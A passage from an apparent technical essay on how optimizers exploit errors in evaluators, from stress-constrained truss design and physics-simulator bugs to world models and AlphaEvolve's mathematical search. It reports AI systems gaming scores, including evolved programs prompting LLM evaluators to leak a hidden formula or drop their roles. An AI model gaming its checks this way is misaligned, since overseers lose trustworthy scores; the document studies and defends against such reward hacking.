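In the lighter design, bar 1 carries the load of 40 alone, so it needs a cross-section of 40/5 = 8. Bar 2 carries the load of 30 alone and needs 30/20 = 1.5. The third load compresses bar 1 with a force of 20 and pulls on bar 2 with a force of 28.3, which gives stresses of 2.5 and 18.9, both within the limits. The weight is 8√2 + 1.5 = 12.81.

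To see why an optimizer doesn't find this design, add a very thin bar 3 to it. The bar is too weak to affect the joint's movement, so it stretches as far as the joint moves. Its stress depends on this stretch and not on its own thickness. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the cross-sections of the other bars, the stress in bar 3 under the third load is

$$\sigma_3=\frac{20}{A_1}+\frac{20\sqrt2}{A_2}=2.5+18.9=21.4,$$

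more than four times the limit. As the bar gets thinner, the force in it goes to zero but the stress stays at 21.4. Cheng and Jiang call this the limiting stress in *Study on topology optimization with stress constraints*. The optimizer can reduce it only by thickening the other bars, which makes the truss heavier:

| Cross-section of bar 3 | Lightest permitted bar 1 | Lightest permitted bar 2 | Total weight |
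|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 7.10 | 1.85 | 15.99 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 4.00 | 16.49 |
| 1 | 7.16 | 7.30 | 18.84 |
| just above 0 | 8.00 | 11.31 | 22.63 |
| 0 (bar removed) | 8.00 | 1.50 | 12.81 |

An optimizer that accepts only small improvements stops at 15.99. To go further, it would have to raise the weight by 42%, remove the bar completely and only then thin bar 2. Engineers call the two-bar design a singular optimum because only an infinitely narrow path connects it to the other permitted designs. Older methods that resize each bar in proportion to its stress do no better, because they would make a thin bar 3 about four times as thick at the next step. Hajela explained the effect in a 1982 thesis, but according to Rozvany the thesis went largely unnoticed until 2000.

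A real thin bar would reach the stress of 21.4 and break, but the other two bars can carry every load without it. Some programs use a very thin bar to represent a missing one, as topology optimization does when it keeps every density above a small minimum. Such a program then rejects a sound design because of stress in a bar that nobody will build.

The same happens in continuous material. In *Topology and generalized shape optimization*, Duysinx, Van Miegroet and colleagues optimized a region where the best structure has two bars. The material between the bars stretches with them, so its computed stress stays high as its density falls. Without a correction, the optimizer could not remove all of this material.

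Sved and Ginos's example uses bars with different stress limits, which may make it seem contrived. Rozvany gives an example with a single load and the same stress limits for every bar. The best design again has two bars, and a thin bar added between them would exceed its limit by a third.

Engineers also can't just delete every thin bar. *Multicriterion Compliance Minimization and Stress-constrained Minimum Weight Design of a Three-bar Truss* (Mela, 2011) describes a truss whose best three-bar design has one bar less than a tenth as thick as the others. That design weighs 7.825, while the best two-bar design weighs 7.856. A large truss has far too many possible combinations of bars to optimize each one and see which is best.

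### Loosening the limit

Multiplying the stress limit by the bar's cross-section makes it hold automatically when the bar is gone:

$$(\sigma_i-\sigma_{\lim})\,A_i\le 0 .$$

This puts the two-bar design formally within the rules, but the path to it is as narrow as before. In 1997, Cheng and Guo widened the path by replacing the zero on the right with a small positive number *ε*, a method known as *ε*-relaxation. The permitted stress becomes

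$$\sigma_i\le\sigma_{\lim}+\frac{\varepsilon}{A_i},$$

which hardly changes the limit for a thick bar but allows a very thin one almost any stress. In the three-bar truss, the lightest permitted weights are then:

| Cross-section of bar 3 | *ε* = 0 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| 0.3 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 11.0 |

As bar 3 gets thinner at *ε* = 1, the weight still rises before it falls, so an optimizer that starts with a thick bar can remain stuck. At *ε* = 5, the weight falls steadily, but the design with a weight of 11.0 isn't safe because the stress in bar 1 is 15% above its real limit. Engineers therefore start with a large *ε* and reduce it in stages, so they have to solve a series of problems instead of one. *Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures with Local Stress Constraints* extended the method from trusses to continuous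 material.

Even this gradual approach can fail. In *On the trajectories of the epsilon-relaxation approach for stress-constrained truss topology optimization* (2001), Stolpe and Svanberg constructed trusses whose best relaxed design jumps from one layout to another at arbitrarily small values of *ε*. An optimizer that follows the best design as *ε* shrinks can then end up with the wrong layout. In *A note on stress-constrained truss topology optimization* (2003), they showed that general-purpose optimizers may find singular optima without relaxation if the engineer writes the same problem in a less condensed form.

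*Damage approach* (Verbart, Langelaar and van Keulen, 2015) tests more directly whether an overstressed part matters. The method copies the design, weakens the copy wherever stress exceeds the limit, and requires the copy and the original to have nearly the same compliance. Weakening an overstressed sliver that carries no load doesn't change the compliance, so the sliver no longer blocks the search. The method has to allow a small difference in compliance because a gradient-based optimizer can't reach the optimum if the two must match exactly.

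Limits on buckling can create singular optima too. *On globally stable singular truss topologies* (2005) shows that requiring overall stability can prevent optimizers from reaching the best truss when they approach it through designs containing all the bars.

### Why checking the final design doesn't help

Re-analysis with a better solver can expose a checkerboard because the checkerboard is the final design. If an error instead turned the optimizer away from a better design, re-analysis of the final one will find nothing wrong. Schmit's truss does weigh 15.985 and meet every stress limit, and eight years passed before Sved and Ginos published a lighter one. The sharp drops in the resonator runs were a more visible warning, but they appeared in the search history, not the finished design.

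An engineer can find the error by scoring a design already known to be good, such as the column or the two-bar truss. Such designs can come from theory, experience or another optimizer with different starting points. A large sample of the optimizer's own results is less useful because it contains few of the designs that the error affects.

### Prediction 4: errors against good outputs hold back the search

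Errors that make good designs look bad should slow an optimizer, stop it early or steer it to a worse but genuine solution. They should not fill the results with designs that score well but fail in use. In training with a verifier, the corresponding errors are false negatives. Random false negatives should mostly slow training, because other right answers still earn rewards. Systematic ones should do more lasting harm if the verifier rejects a whole type of good answer, or all the intermediate steps towards it.

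False rejections should also need different remedies from exploits. Stricter checks and worst-case scoring help against exploits but give a false rejection more influence. Trainers would instead have to correct how the verifier judges the rejected answers, or loosen the requirement early in training and tighten it later. Loosening a requirement can let in exploits, as happened with the rule that ignored stress in sparse elements.

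The prediction would be wrong if false negatives alone regularly produced policies whose rewards rose while their true quality fell, or if stricter checking fixed false negatives as effectively as false positives.

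## Simulated creatures and robots that use errors in the physics

Programs that simulate moving bodies calculate motion in small time steps, which causes errors that an optimizer can exploit. Many early cases come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies the best-scoring designs with random changes over many generations. As in RLVR, an exploit has to arise by chance before it can spread.

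In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published first-hand accounts of unexpected results from many research groups. They chose the accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Creatures that gain energy from the solver

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures built from blocks, together with the neural networks that controlled their joints. When he selected for swimming speed, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to Euler's method, which was accurate enough for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast.

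Euler's method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. A weight on a spring shows the consequence. If *x* is its position, *v* its velocity, *h* the time step and *ω* the number of swings per second times 2π, one step gives

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+hv,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v-h\omega^2x .$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2+\omega^2x^2$, and inserting the new values gives

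$$E_{\text{new}}=(1+\omega^2h^2)\,E .$$

A real weight on an ideal spring would keep the same energy. At 1,000 steps per second, a simulated weight that swings once a second gains 4% in energy every second, while one that swings ten times a second has 51 times its initial energy after one second. Testing the simulator on ordinary swimmers would have revealed only a small error, but evolution could reach motions with a much larger one. This fits the first prediction, that the most helpful error an optimizer can reach matters more than the average error. Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

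The contact code also had a bug. If a creature knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air, which helped creatures selected for jumping. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a video of outtakes with such "unexpected methods of cheating".

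When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over. This was not a solver error, because a falling tower really does move fast and would have scored highly under more accurate physics too. The failure called for a different score, as the second prediction says, so Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The force that pushed the cells back out added energy, so the robot vibrated across the ground. If that force acts like a spring, the added energy is proportional to the square of the depth. The depth is proportional to the time step,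 so doubling the step can quadruple the energy.

The robot's design determined how accurate the solver was, unlike in topology optimization, where the engineer sets the mesh. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for the time step.

### The aircraft brake that overflowed

Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft. The aircraft catches a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure every 10 metres. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the aircraft must stop within 335 metres, with at most 360 kilonewtons of force in the cable and at most 2.8 g of deceleration for the pilot.

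Lehman and colleagues report that evolution produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored a violent stop as gentle. An unsigned 32-bit integer, for example, rolls over to 0 when 1 is added to its maximum value of 4,294,967,295. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so the roll-over probably happened in an integer or a conversion.

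Feldt became suspicious because the task should have been difficult. More test cases might not have exposed the fault. In his 1998 study, he tested each finished program on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed, but he used the same simulator that had scored the programs during evolution. He called this evaluation software "a single point of failure". None of the study's 80 programs was perfect, and the best failed 392 of the tests.

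Fixing such faults one at a time works if the optimizer can reach only a few of them. In the video game NERO, evolved robots wiggled up vertical walls because of a bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls. The approach failed when William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model from a group of physicists. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, evolution produced another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

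Reinforcement learning also finds these faults. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, cites OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents, which learned to exploit the physics engine to gain an advantage. The review calls this interesting in a purely simulated study but highly undesirable when the policy has to control a real robot.

### Why a sample of simulators overstates performance

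Even a simulator with the right equations needs values for masses, friction and delays, which engineers know only roughly. They can draw many sets of plausible values and train a policy on all the resulting simulators. But the policy then fits those particular sets, so it scores higher on them than it would on new ones.

Suppose that a robot has to slide a puck to a mark, and that its score is minus the square of the distance by which it misses. The right strength of push, *ξ*, depends on the floor and varies with a variance of 1. A push of strength *θ* then scores

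$$J(\theta,\xi)=-(\theta-\xi)^2 .$$

The best single push for all floors is the average *ξ*, with an expected score of −1. A robot that trains on *n* floors instead learns the average *ξ* of those floors. Its expected score is −(1 − 1/*n*) on the training floors and −(1 + 1/*n*) on new ones. With five training floors, these expected scores are −0.8 and −1.2. With 50, they are −0.98 and −1.02.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define two quantities that the example separates. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected score over all possible simulators and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ the average over *n* sampled ones. The simulation optimization bias is

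$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\;\ge 0,$$

which is the optimizer's curse applied to a sample of simulators. The optimality gap of a trained policy $\theta^c$ is what it loses compared with the best policy:

$$G(\theta^c)=\max_\theta J(\theta)-J(\theta^c)\;\ge 0 .$$

In the puck example, both equal 1/*n*. The first paper on the method, *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018), called the second quantity "simulation optimization bias".

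Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult that may be on Mars or Venus and should shoot as low as possible. When they sampled the planet 30 times, the lowest average height found in simulation was about 0.91 metres below the lowest that any policy could really achieve.

### A stopping rule based on the gap

Nobody can compute the gap directly, because that would take infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues estimate it with

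$$\hat G_n(\theta^c)=\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)-\hat J_n(\theta^c),$$

calculated on simulators that the policy has not trained on. On its own training simulators, a fully trained policy is already the best, so the estimate would be zero. On *n* new floors, the expected estimate for the puck robot is 2/*n*. That is the true gap of 1/*n* plus a bias of 1/*n*, because the policy used for comparison is itself fitted to those floors. The estimate is therefore cautious on average. The 2018 paper stated that it could never fall below the true gap, but the 2019 paper found that it sometimes does in individual runs.

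Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses the estimate to decide when to stop training:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. On each, continue training from the candidate to get a reference policy.
3. Run the candidate and the reference in each new simulator, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
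4. If the reference does worse, use a better reference if there is one. Otherwise count the difference as zero.
5. Resample the recorded differences many times to find how uncertain their average is, and calculate an upper bound on the gap.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen limit. Otherwise draw more simulators and start again.

The upper bound is

$$U=2\bar G-Q_\alpha ,$$

where $\bar G$ is the average difference and $Q_\alpha$ is the value below which a fraction *α* of the resampled averages fall. If the average is 40 and 5% of the resampled averages fall below 30, the bound is 50. With a probability of roughly 95%, the candidate's average loss on simulators drawn in the same way is then no more than 50.

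The method needs a lot of computing time because it trains every reference policy only to judge the candidate. It also relies on good references. If the optimizer can't improve on a poor candidate, the estimated gap will be small even though a much better policy exists.

### Tests in another engine and on hardware

The 2018 experiments used a simulated robot arm that balances a ball on a plate. A total reward above 350 meant the ball quickly came to rest at the centre, 300 to 350 was good, and below 100 was complete failure. The guarantee for one finished policy bounded its average loss at 55.34, slightly more than the 50 points between 300 and 350.

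Muratore and colleagues then trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet, with the settings matched as closely as possible. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, but the drop was smaller for those trained on varied simulators. A conventional controller, calculated from equations without training in either engine, did well in both. This suggests that some of the learned policies' performance depended on details of Vortex.

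The 2019 experiments used two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. Policies trained in a single simulator solved the simulated tasks, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most cases without further training.

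These results show that varied training helps a policy transfer to hardware, but not how many of the failures were exploits. A policy can also fail because the simulator's friction was wrong, even if its behavior was sensible for that friction. Muratore and colleagues suspected this happened in the ball experiment.

### Domain randomization

Engineers call training on randomly varied simulators domain randomization. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes it as

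$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_\phi}\big[J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where *m* is a simulated world, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $p_\phi$ describes how often each world occurs, for example through ranges for masses and damping.

Domain randomization resembles the robust formulation from structural optimization, which scores eroded and dilated versions of a design, but it varies the simulator instead of the design. This affects which exploits each method can remove. Erosion breaks every one-node hinge because all such hinges are thin. Varying the friction removes an exploit only if the exploit depends on a particular friction. Cheney's robots would probably have vibrated across both slippery and rough floors, because their energy came from the long time step.

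The robust formulation usually improves performance in the worst simulator, while domain randomization usually improves the average across simulators. A policy can have a good average and still fail completely in a few simulators, as happened with the hinged mechanism. EPOpt, which concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, did better in the 2018 tests when the ball had very low rolling friction, but worse in most other conditions. Some methods go further and train an opponent to disturb the robot. Muratore and colleagues warn that an opponent without limits can make the task impossible, so the policy learns nothing.

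*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* points out that a program choosing the randomization ranges to raise the simulated score may simply make the task easier. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, avoid this by choosing the ranges according to how well the resulting policies perform on the real robot.

### Noise where the simulator is unreliable

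In the mid-1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the effect of noise in a simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors (*Noise and The Reality Gap*). In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi then set out conditions under which evolved controllers should work on a real robot.

In Jakobi's approach, the engineer builds a reasonably good model of the few physical interactions that the task needs, such as how the wheels move the robot, and varies them slightly to allow for the remaining error. The engineer varies all the simulator's other features widely and at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on those features will fail in some trials, so evolution favours controllers that ignore them. The simulator can then be crude and fast, because its errors do little harm if no successful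 controller relies on them.

The noise has to resemble the real errors. *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* (Meeden, 1998) found that some groups of sensors err together, whereas simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Suppose a controller averages eight sensors, each with an error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of about 3.5%, but if the sensors all err together, the error stays at 10%. A controller trained with independent noise can therefore learn to trust an average that is much less reliable on the real robot. Meeden combined independent and shared noise, and the evolved controllers transferred better.

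### Errors that every simulator shares

Randomization cannot reveal an effect that all the simulators leave out. Suppose the real floors in the puck example need a push stronger by 2 than the simulators predict. A robot trained on 50 simulated floors scores −0.98 in training, and its expected estimated gap is only 0.04. On real floors it scores about −5, while the best push would score −1. More simulators would shrink the estimated gap further but leave the real loss almost unchanged.

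Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones. All their policies did worse than expected on the real cart and pole, which they attribute to a worn plastic gear that the simulator didn't model.

*PGDG* (2026) reports a similar problem with a two-armed robot that handles cardboard boxes. In 40 real trials per task, the most common failure was that the box slipped. The simulator treated the box as rigid, although real cardboard gives way and its edges become rounder where the robot presses on it. Varying the starting position does not correct this error, but policies whose training data included physically simulated recoveries did better on all four tasks than policies whose data varied only in position. They had learned to recover from some slips, whatever the cause. These slips were ordinary modelling failures,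 since the policy gained nothing in simulation from the box being rigid.

### Exploits of learned world models

Many newer systems replace the engineer's equations with a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict what follows each action. The model can be very wrong about situations missing from that data. *RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as finding transitions that the model misjudges and that earn high returns in simulation but not in reality.

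*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a policy may plan, within which a less strict form of exploitation can't occur.

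Grasping provides clear examples because contact is hard to predict. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner inside world models for a simulated task with a cube. In one of them, LeWM, the arm could miss the cube and the model would still predict that the cube stuck to it. The paper notes that better search can't correct this. The researchers instead ran the planner in the simulated task, collected its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success rates rose for LeWM and for a second model, PLDM:

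| World model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, easy | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| LeWM, hard | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, easy | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM, hard | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The false grasps became much rarer in LeWM, but the paper doesn't establish when exploitation will return. The planner had reached up to 93% success with a seriously flawed model, so a high success rate doesn't show that a model is free of exploits. Success rates also don't separate failures caused by exploits from other failures.

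*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) tested the same repair on hardware, with a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to grasp and lift a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box in the world model then jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. The new model no longer predicted the jump. Because the policy led the robot to the flaw, the recordings covered the situations where the model was wrong. Deliberately running a policy that exploits a flaw on a real robot is only sensible when failure is harmless, as it is when a hand misses a box.

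*HaWMPO* (2026) covers robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It describes how false predictions in an imagined sequence produce false rewards, and it proposes a training method that reduces their influence on the policy.

The direct way to measure exploitation is to compare the return a model predicts for a policy with the return the policy actually gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did this for a simulated two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The differences were small, so the policy was probably not exploiting the model. The paper suggests this is because the planner plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step, so it observes the result of a wrong prediction before relying on the next one. This is a single task, but it shows that an imperfect model doesn't always lead to serious exploitation.

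### Corrections from real contacts

Engineers also use real data to correct ordinary physics engines. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate the collisions of the simulator MuJoCo, then corrected it with about ten real collisions. They first adjusted the main contact parameters, then made small changes to the network, stopping early to avoid overfitting the few examples. Policies trained with the corrected simulator succeeded twice as often in a task requiring a series of pushes. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) similarly learns a correction to a standard simulator from touch sensors on real robot hands.

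*ConCent* (2026) restricts which contacts the policy may use. It adjusts the simulated shapes until the simulator reproduces one real demonstration, then records which contacts occur and in what order. Training keeps the policy close to that sequence, which prevents it from using contacts that never occur in reality. The restriction can also exclude good solutions that use different contacts, just as a minimum bar size can exclude good designs in topology optimization.

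Another option is to leave the simulator as it is and correct the policy. *ReDex* (2026) trains robot hands in simulation with randomized object properties, controller settings and noise. A person then physically corrects individual fingers on the real hand while the original policy controls the others, and a new policy learns from these corrections. The paper lists surface friction, weight distribution and wear among the differences between simulation and reality that still need attention after randomized training.

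If a hardware test uses only one machine, a design can pass by relying on that machine's quirks. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit directly on a chip, without a simulator. It did its job perfectly, but it relied on peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

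## Automated search against numerical score functions in mathematics and code

Evolution in a physics simulator changes designs at random, whereas AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to change computer programs. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592.

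AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

1. The user writes an evaluator, a program that gives each candidate a score, and supplies a simple starting program.
2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The best programs go on to the next round.

In most of these experiments, the evolved program was itself a search procedure. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and it received that object's score. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects, and a search that large can find even very rare evaluator errors. Some evolved programs also followed gradients of the score, as a structural optimizer does.

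### Two impossible scores

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators were exploitable because they tested a condition, such as positivity, at only a limited number of points when it had to hold at every point.

The first problem they tried asks how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score to maximize is

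$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2},$$

and mathematicians had already proved that it can't exceed 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically, from the function's values at selected points. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

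Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width *h*. This setup improved the known bounds in several related problems. It also makes an exact evaluator possible. If the function has the value $a_i$ on interval *i*, its overlap at a shift of *kh* is exactly $h\sum_i a_i a_{i+k}$, and the overlap changes linearly between two such shifts. If 1 is a multiple of *h*, the minimum must therefore occur at one of these shifts, so testing them is enough. Gupta and colleagues' rule for finite elements similarly keeps the design from having more detail than the solver can represent.

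The second case concerns networks of points joined by edges. A network's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. Mathematicians already know the answer, so the team could compare the results with the true curve. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's two densities as a dot, connected neighbouring dots with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

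AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the true curve allows. All its networks were valid. The area was too small because the true curve consists of arches, and a straight line between the ends of an arch passes below it. For example, the lowest triangle density rises from 0 to 0.222 between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3. Halfway along, the true value is 0.119, but the straight line gives 0.111. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the straight lines between them reduced the area most.

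The team replaced the lines with a proven bound. The lowest triangle density never falls as edge density rises, and its slope never exceeds 3. Halfway along the same arch, this bound guarantees only that the value is at most 0.222. The new evaluator therefore never underestimates the area, and AlphaEvolve can lower its score only by finding networks with fewer triangles or by spreading the 100 networks better over the range of edge densities. With this change, its results converged to the correct curve.

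### Checking positivity at sampled points

Suppose that a function *f* must be at least zero everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x)=-\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is zero at all eleven test points and negative everywhere else, falling to −1 halfway between them. Testing 101 points would catch this function, but $-\sin^2(100\pi x)$ would still pass. As long as the optimizer can use any function, a finer test only requires finer waves.

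A limit on the slope closes the gap. If the slope is never steeper than *L* and the test points are *h* apart, every *x* lies within *h*/2 of some test point $x_i$, so

$$f(x)\ge f(x_i)-\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If the evaluator requires *f* to be at least *Lh*/2 at every test point, *f* can't be negative anywhere. With *L* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the required margin is 0.1. The wavy function has slopes of up to 31.4, which exceeds the limit of 2. If the evaluator allowed such slopes, the margin would be 1.57 and the function would fail. Slope constraints on density likewise keep a structure from having details finer than a chosen size.

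The evaluator has to enforce the slope limit rather than assume it. For a polynomial $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots$ on the interval from 0 to 1, it can calculate an upper bound on the slope from the coefficients, $L=\sum_k k\,|a_k|$. In one of the AlphaEvolve problems, every coefficient was 1 or −1, so the bound for degree *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Georgiev and colleagues tested these polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. Because the slope is bounded, a second test with closely enough spaced points leaves little room for an exploit.

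The margin also rejects some good functions. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x* is never negative on this range, but it fails at *x* = 0 however small *h* is. This matters because the best function often touches the limit somewhere. One solution is to build the contact into the formula by writing $f(x)=(x-a)^2g(x)$. The square can't be negative, so the evaluator only has to test *g*, which can stay well above zero. For two related problems about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues similarly used functions with prescribed double roots, points where a function touches zero without crossing it.

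### Exact and interval arithmetic

Ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits and round off the rest. As a result, 3 × 0.1 is not quite equal to 0.3, and a program can wrongly conclude that the point (3, 0.3) does not lie on the line *y* = 0.1*x*. If the program accepts near misses to avoid this error, an optimizer can score by finding points that are close to the line but not on it.

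Exact arithmetic with fractions removes the rounding but takes longer. In one of the sign-change problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. In the other, they needed both fractions and extra digits to get a usable evaluator. Exact arithmetic doesn't close the gaps between test points, because $\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is exactly zero at every test point.

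Interval arithmetic deals with both problems by calculating with whole ranges of numbers. Take $f(x)=x^2-x+0.3$, whose lowest value is 0.05. If *x* lies between *a* and *a* + *w*, with *a* at least zero, then $x^2$ is at least $a^2$ and −*x* is at least −(*a* + *w*), so

$$f(x)\ge f(a)-w .$$

For the whole range from 0 to 1, this gives a lower bound of −0.7, which is too low to prove that *f* is positive. With 25 pieces of width 0.04, every lower bound is at least 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, which proves it. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can't invalidate the proof. An interval check may fail to confirm a good function, which can slow a search, but it never accepts a bad one, so the search can't exploit its errors.

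A tolerance can be just as safe if a theorem supports it. In the sphere problem, the evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped, and once the total fell below about $10^{-20}$, a simple argument showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby. For another problem, about points on a sphere, the researchers accepted errors below $10^{-8}$ and left the proof for later work, so those results are very precise but unproven candidates. For one construction, they had a separate AI system write a formal proof that a computer could check.

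### Other safeguards

Many of the evaluators in the paper contain safeguards against errors of this kind, most of them apparently precautions:

| Problem | Weakness of a simple evaluator | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Long cylinders that all touch one another | Numerical errors when cylinders are nearly parallel | Count only contacts inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| Convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Corners moved very close together or far apart | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
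| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Rounding decides whether a point is on a line | Whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes |
| Many points without a large convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide or nearly form a line | Reject such arrangements |
| Largest object that fits through a corridor with two bends | Geometry software accumulates errors over thousands of steps | Count only volume that certainly stays inside |

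Some of these safeguards exclude good candidates. For instance, certain arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid. The corridor check is also conservative, guaranteeing a volume of 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's best object, while the team's estimate is 1.84. Even the guaranteed value is higher than the estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

An evaluator can also compute a score correctly but measure the wrong thing. In one problem about sets of *N* numbers, mathematicians want to know how a certain quantity grows as *N* becomes very large. AlphaEvolve found sets that beat the expected growth rate of $N^{3/2}$ at the sizes tested. The calculation was right, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage would disappear for larger sets. The evaluator measured particular sizes, while the team wanted the long-run trend. Checking the same sets more accurately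 would not have exposed this specification error.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) describes running about ten experiments on each of three problems and closing loopholes in the scoring between runs. Each experiment lasted from a few hours to two days. Several short runs worked better for finding loopholes than a single long one.

Bérczi's evaluators also resemble the robust formulation from structural optimization. Renumbering the points of a network doesn't change the network, so a sound method should work under any numbering. The evaluator randomly renumbers each test case several times and usually counts the worst result or one close to it, which penalizes programs that rely on a particular numbering. Unlike Sigmund's inverter, which lost some of its movement when eroded, a method that ignores the numbering loses no performance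 when it changes.

### Language models inside the evaluator

The paper's other exploits took advantage of cheap language models in the evaluator. In a guessing game, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and they could pay to question a language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found ways to phrase the questions so that the model sometimes repeated the formula. The team then allowed only "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model's answers were still often wrong.

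In a logic puzzle with three guards, the evaluator made both kinds of error because it relied on cheap models to play the guards. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it won only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began instructing the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and this exploit eventually won the full $110.

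### GPU kernels and Sakana AI's correction

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), for example to multiply two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, contains 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used software library. A new kernel passes if its outputs match the reference within a tolerance on random inputs, and its score is how many times faster it runs than the reference.

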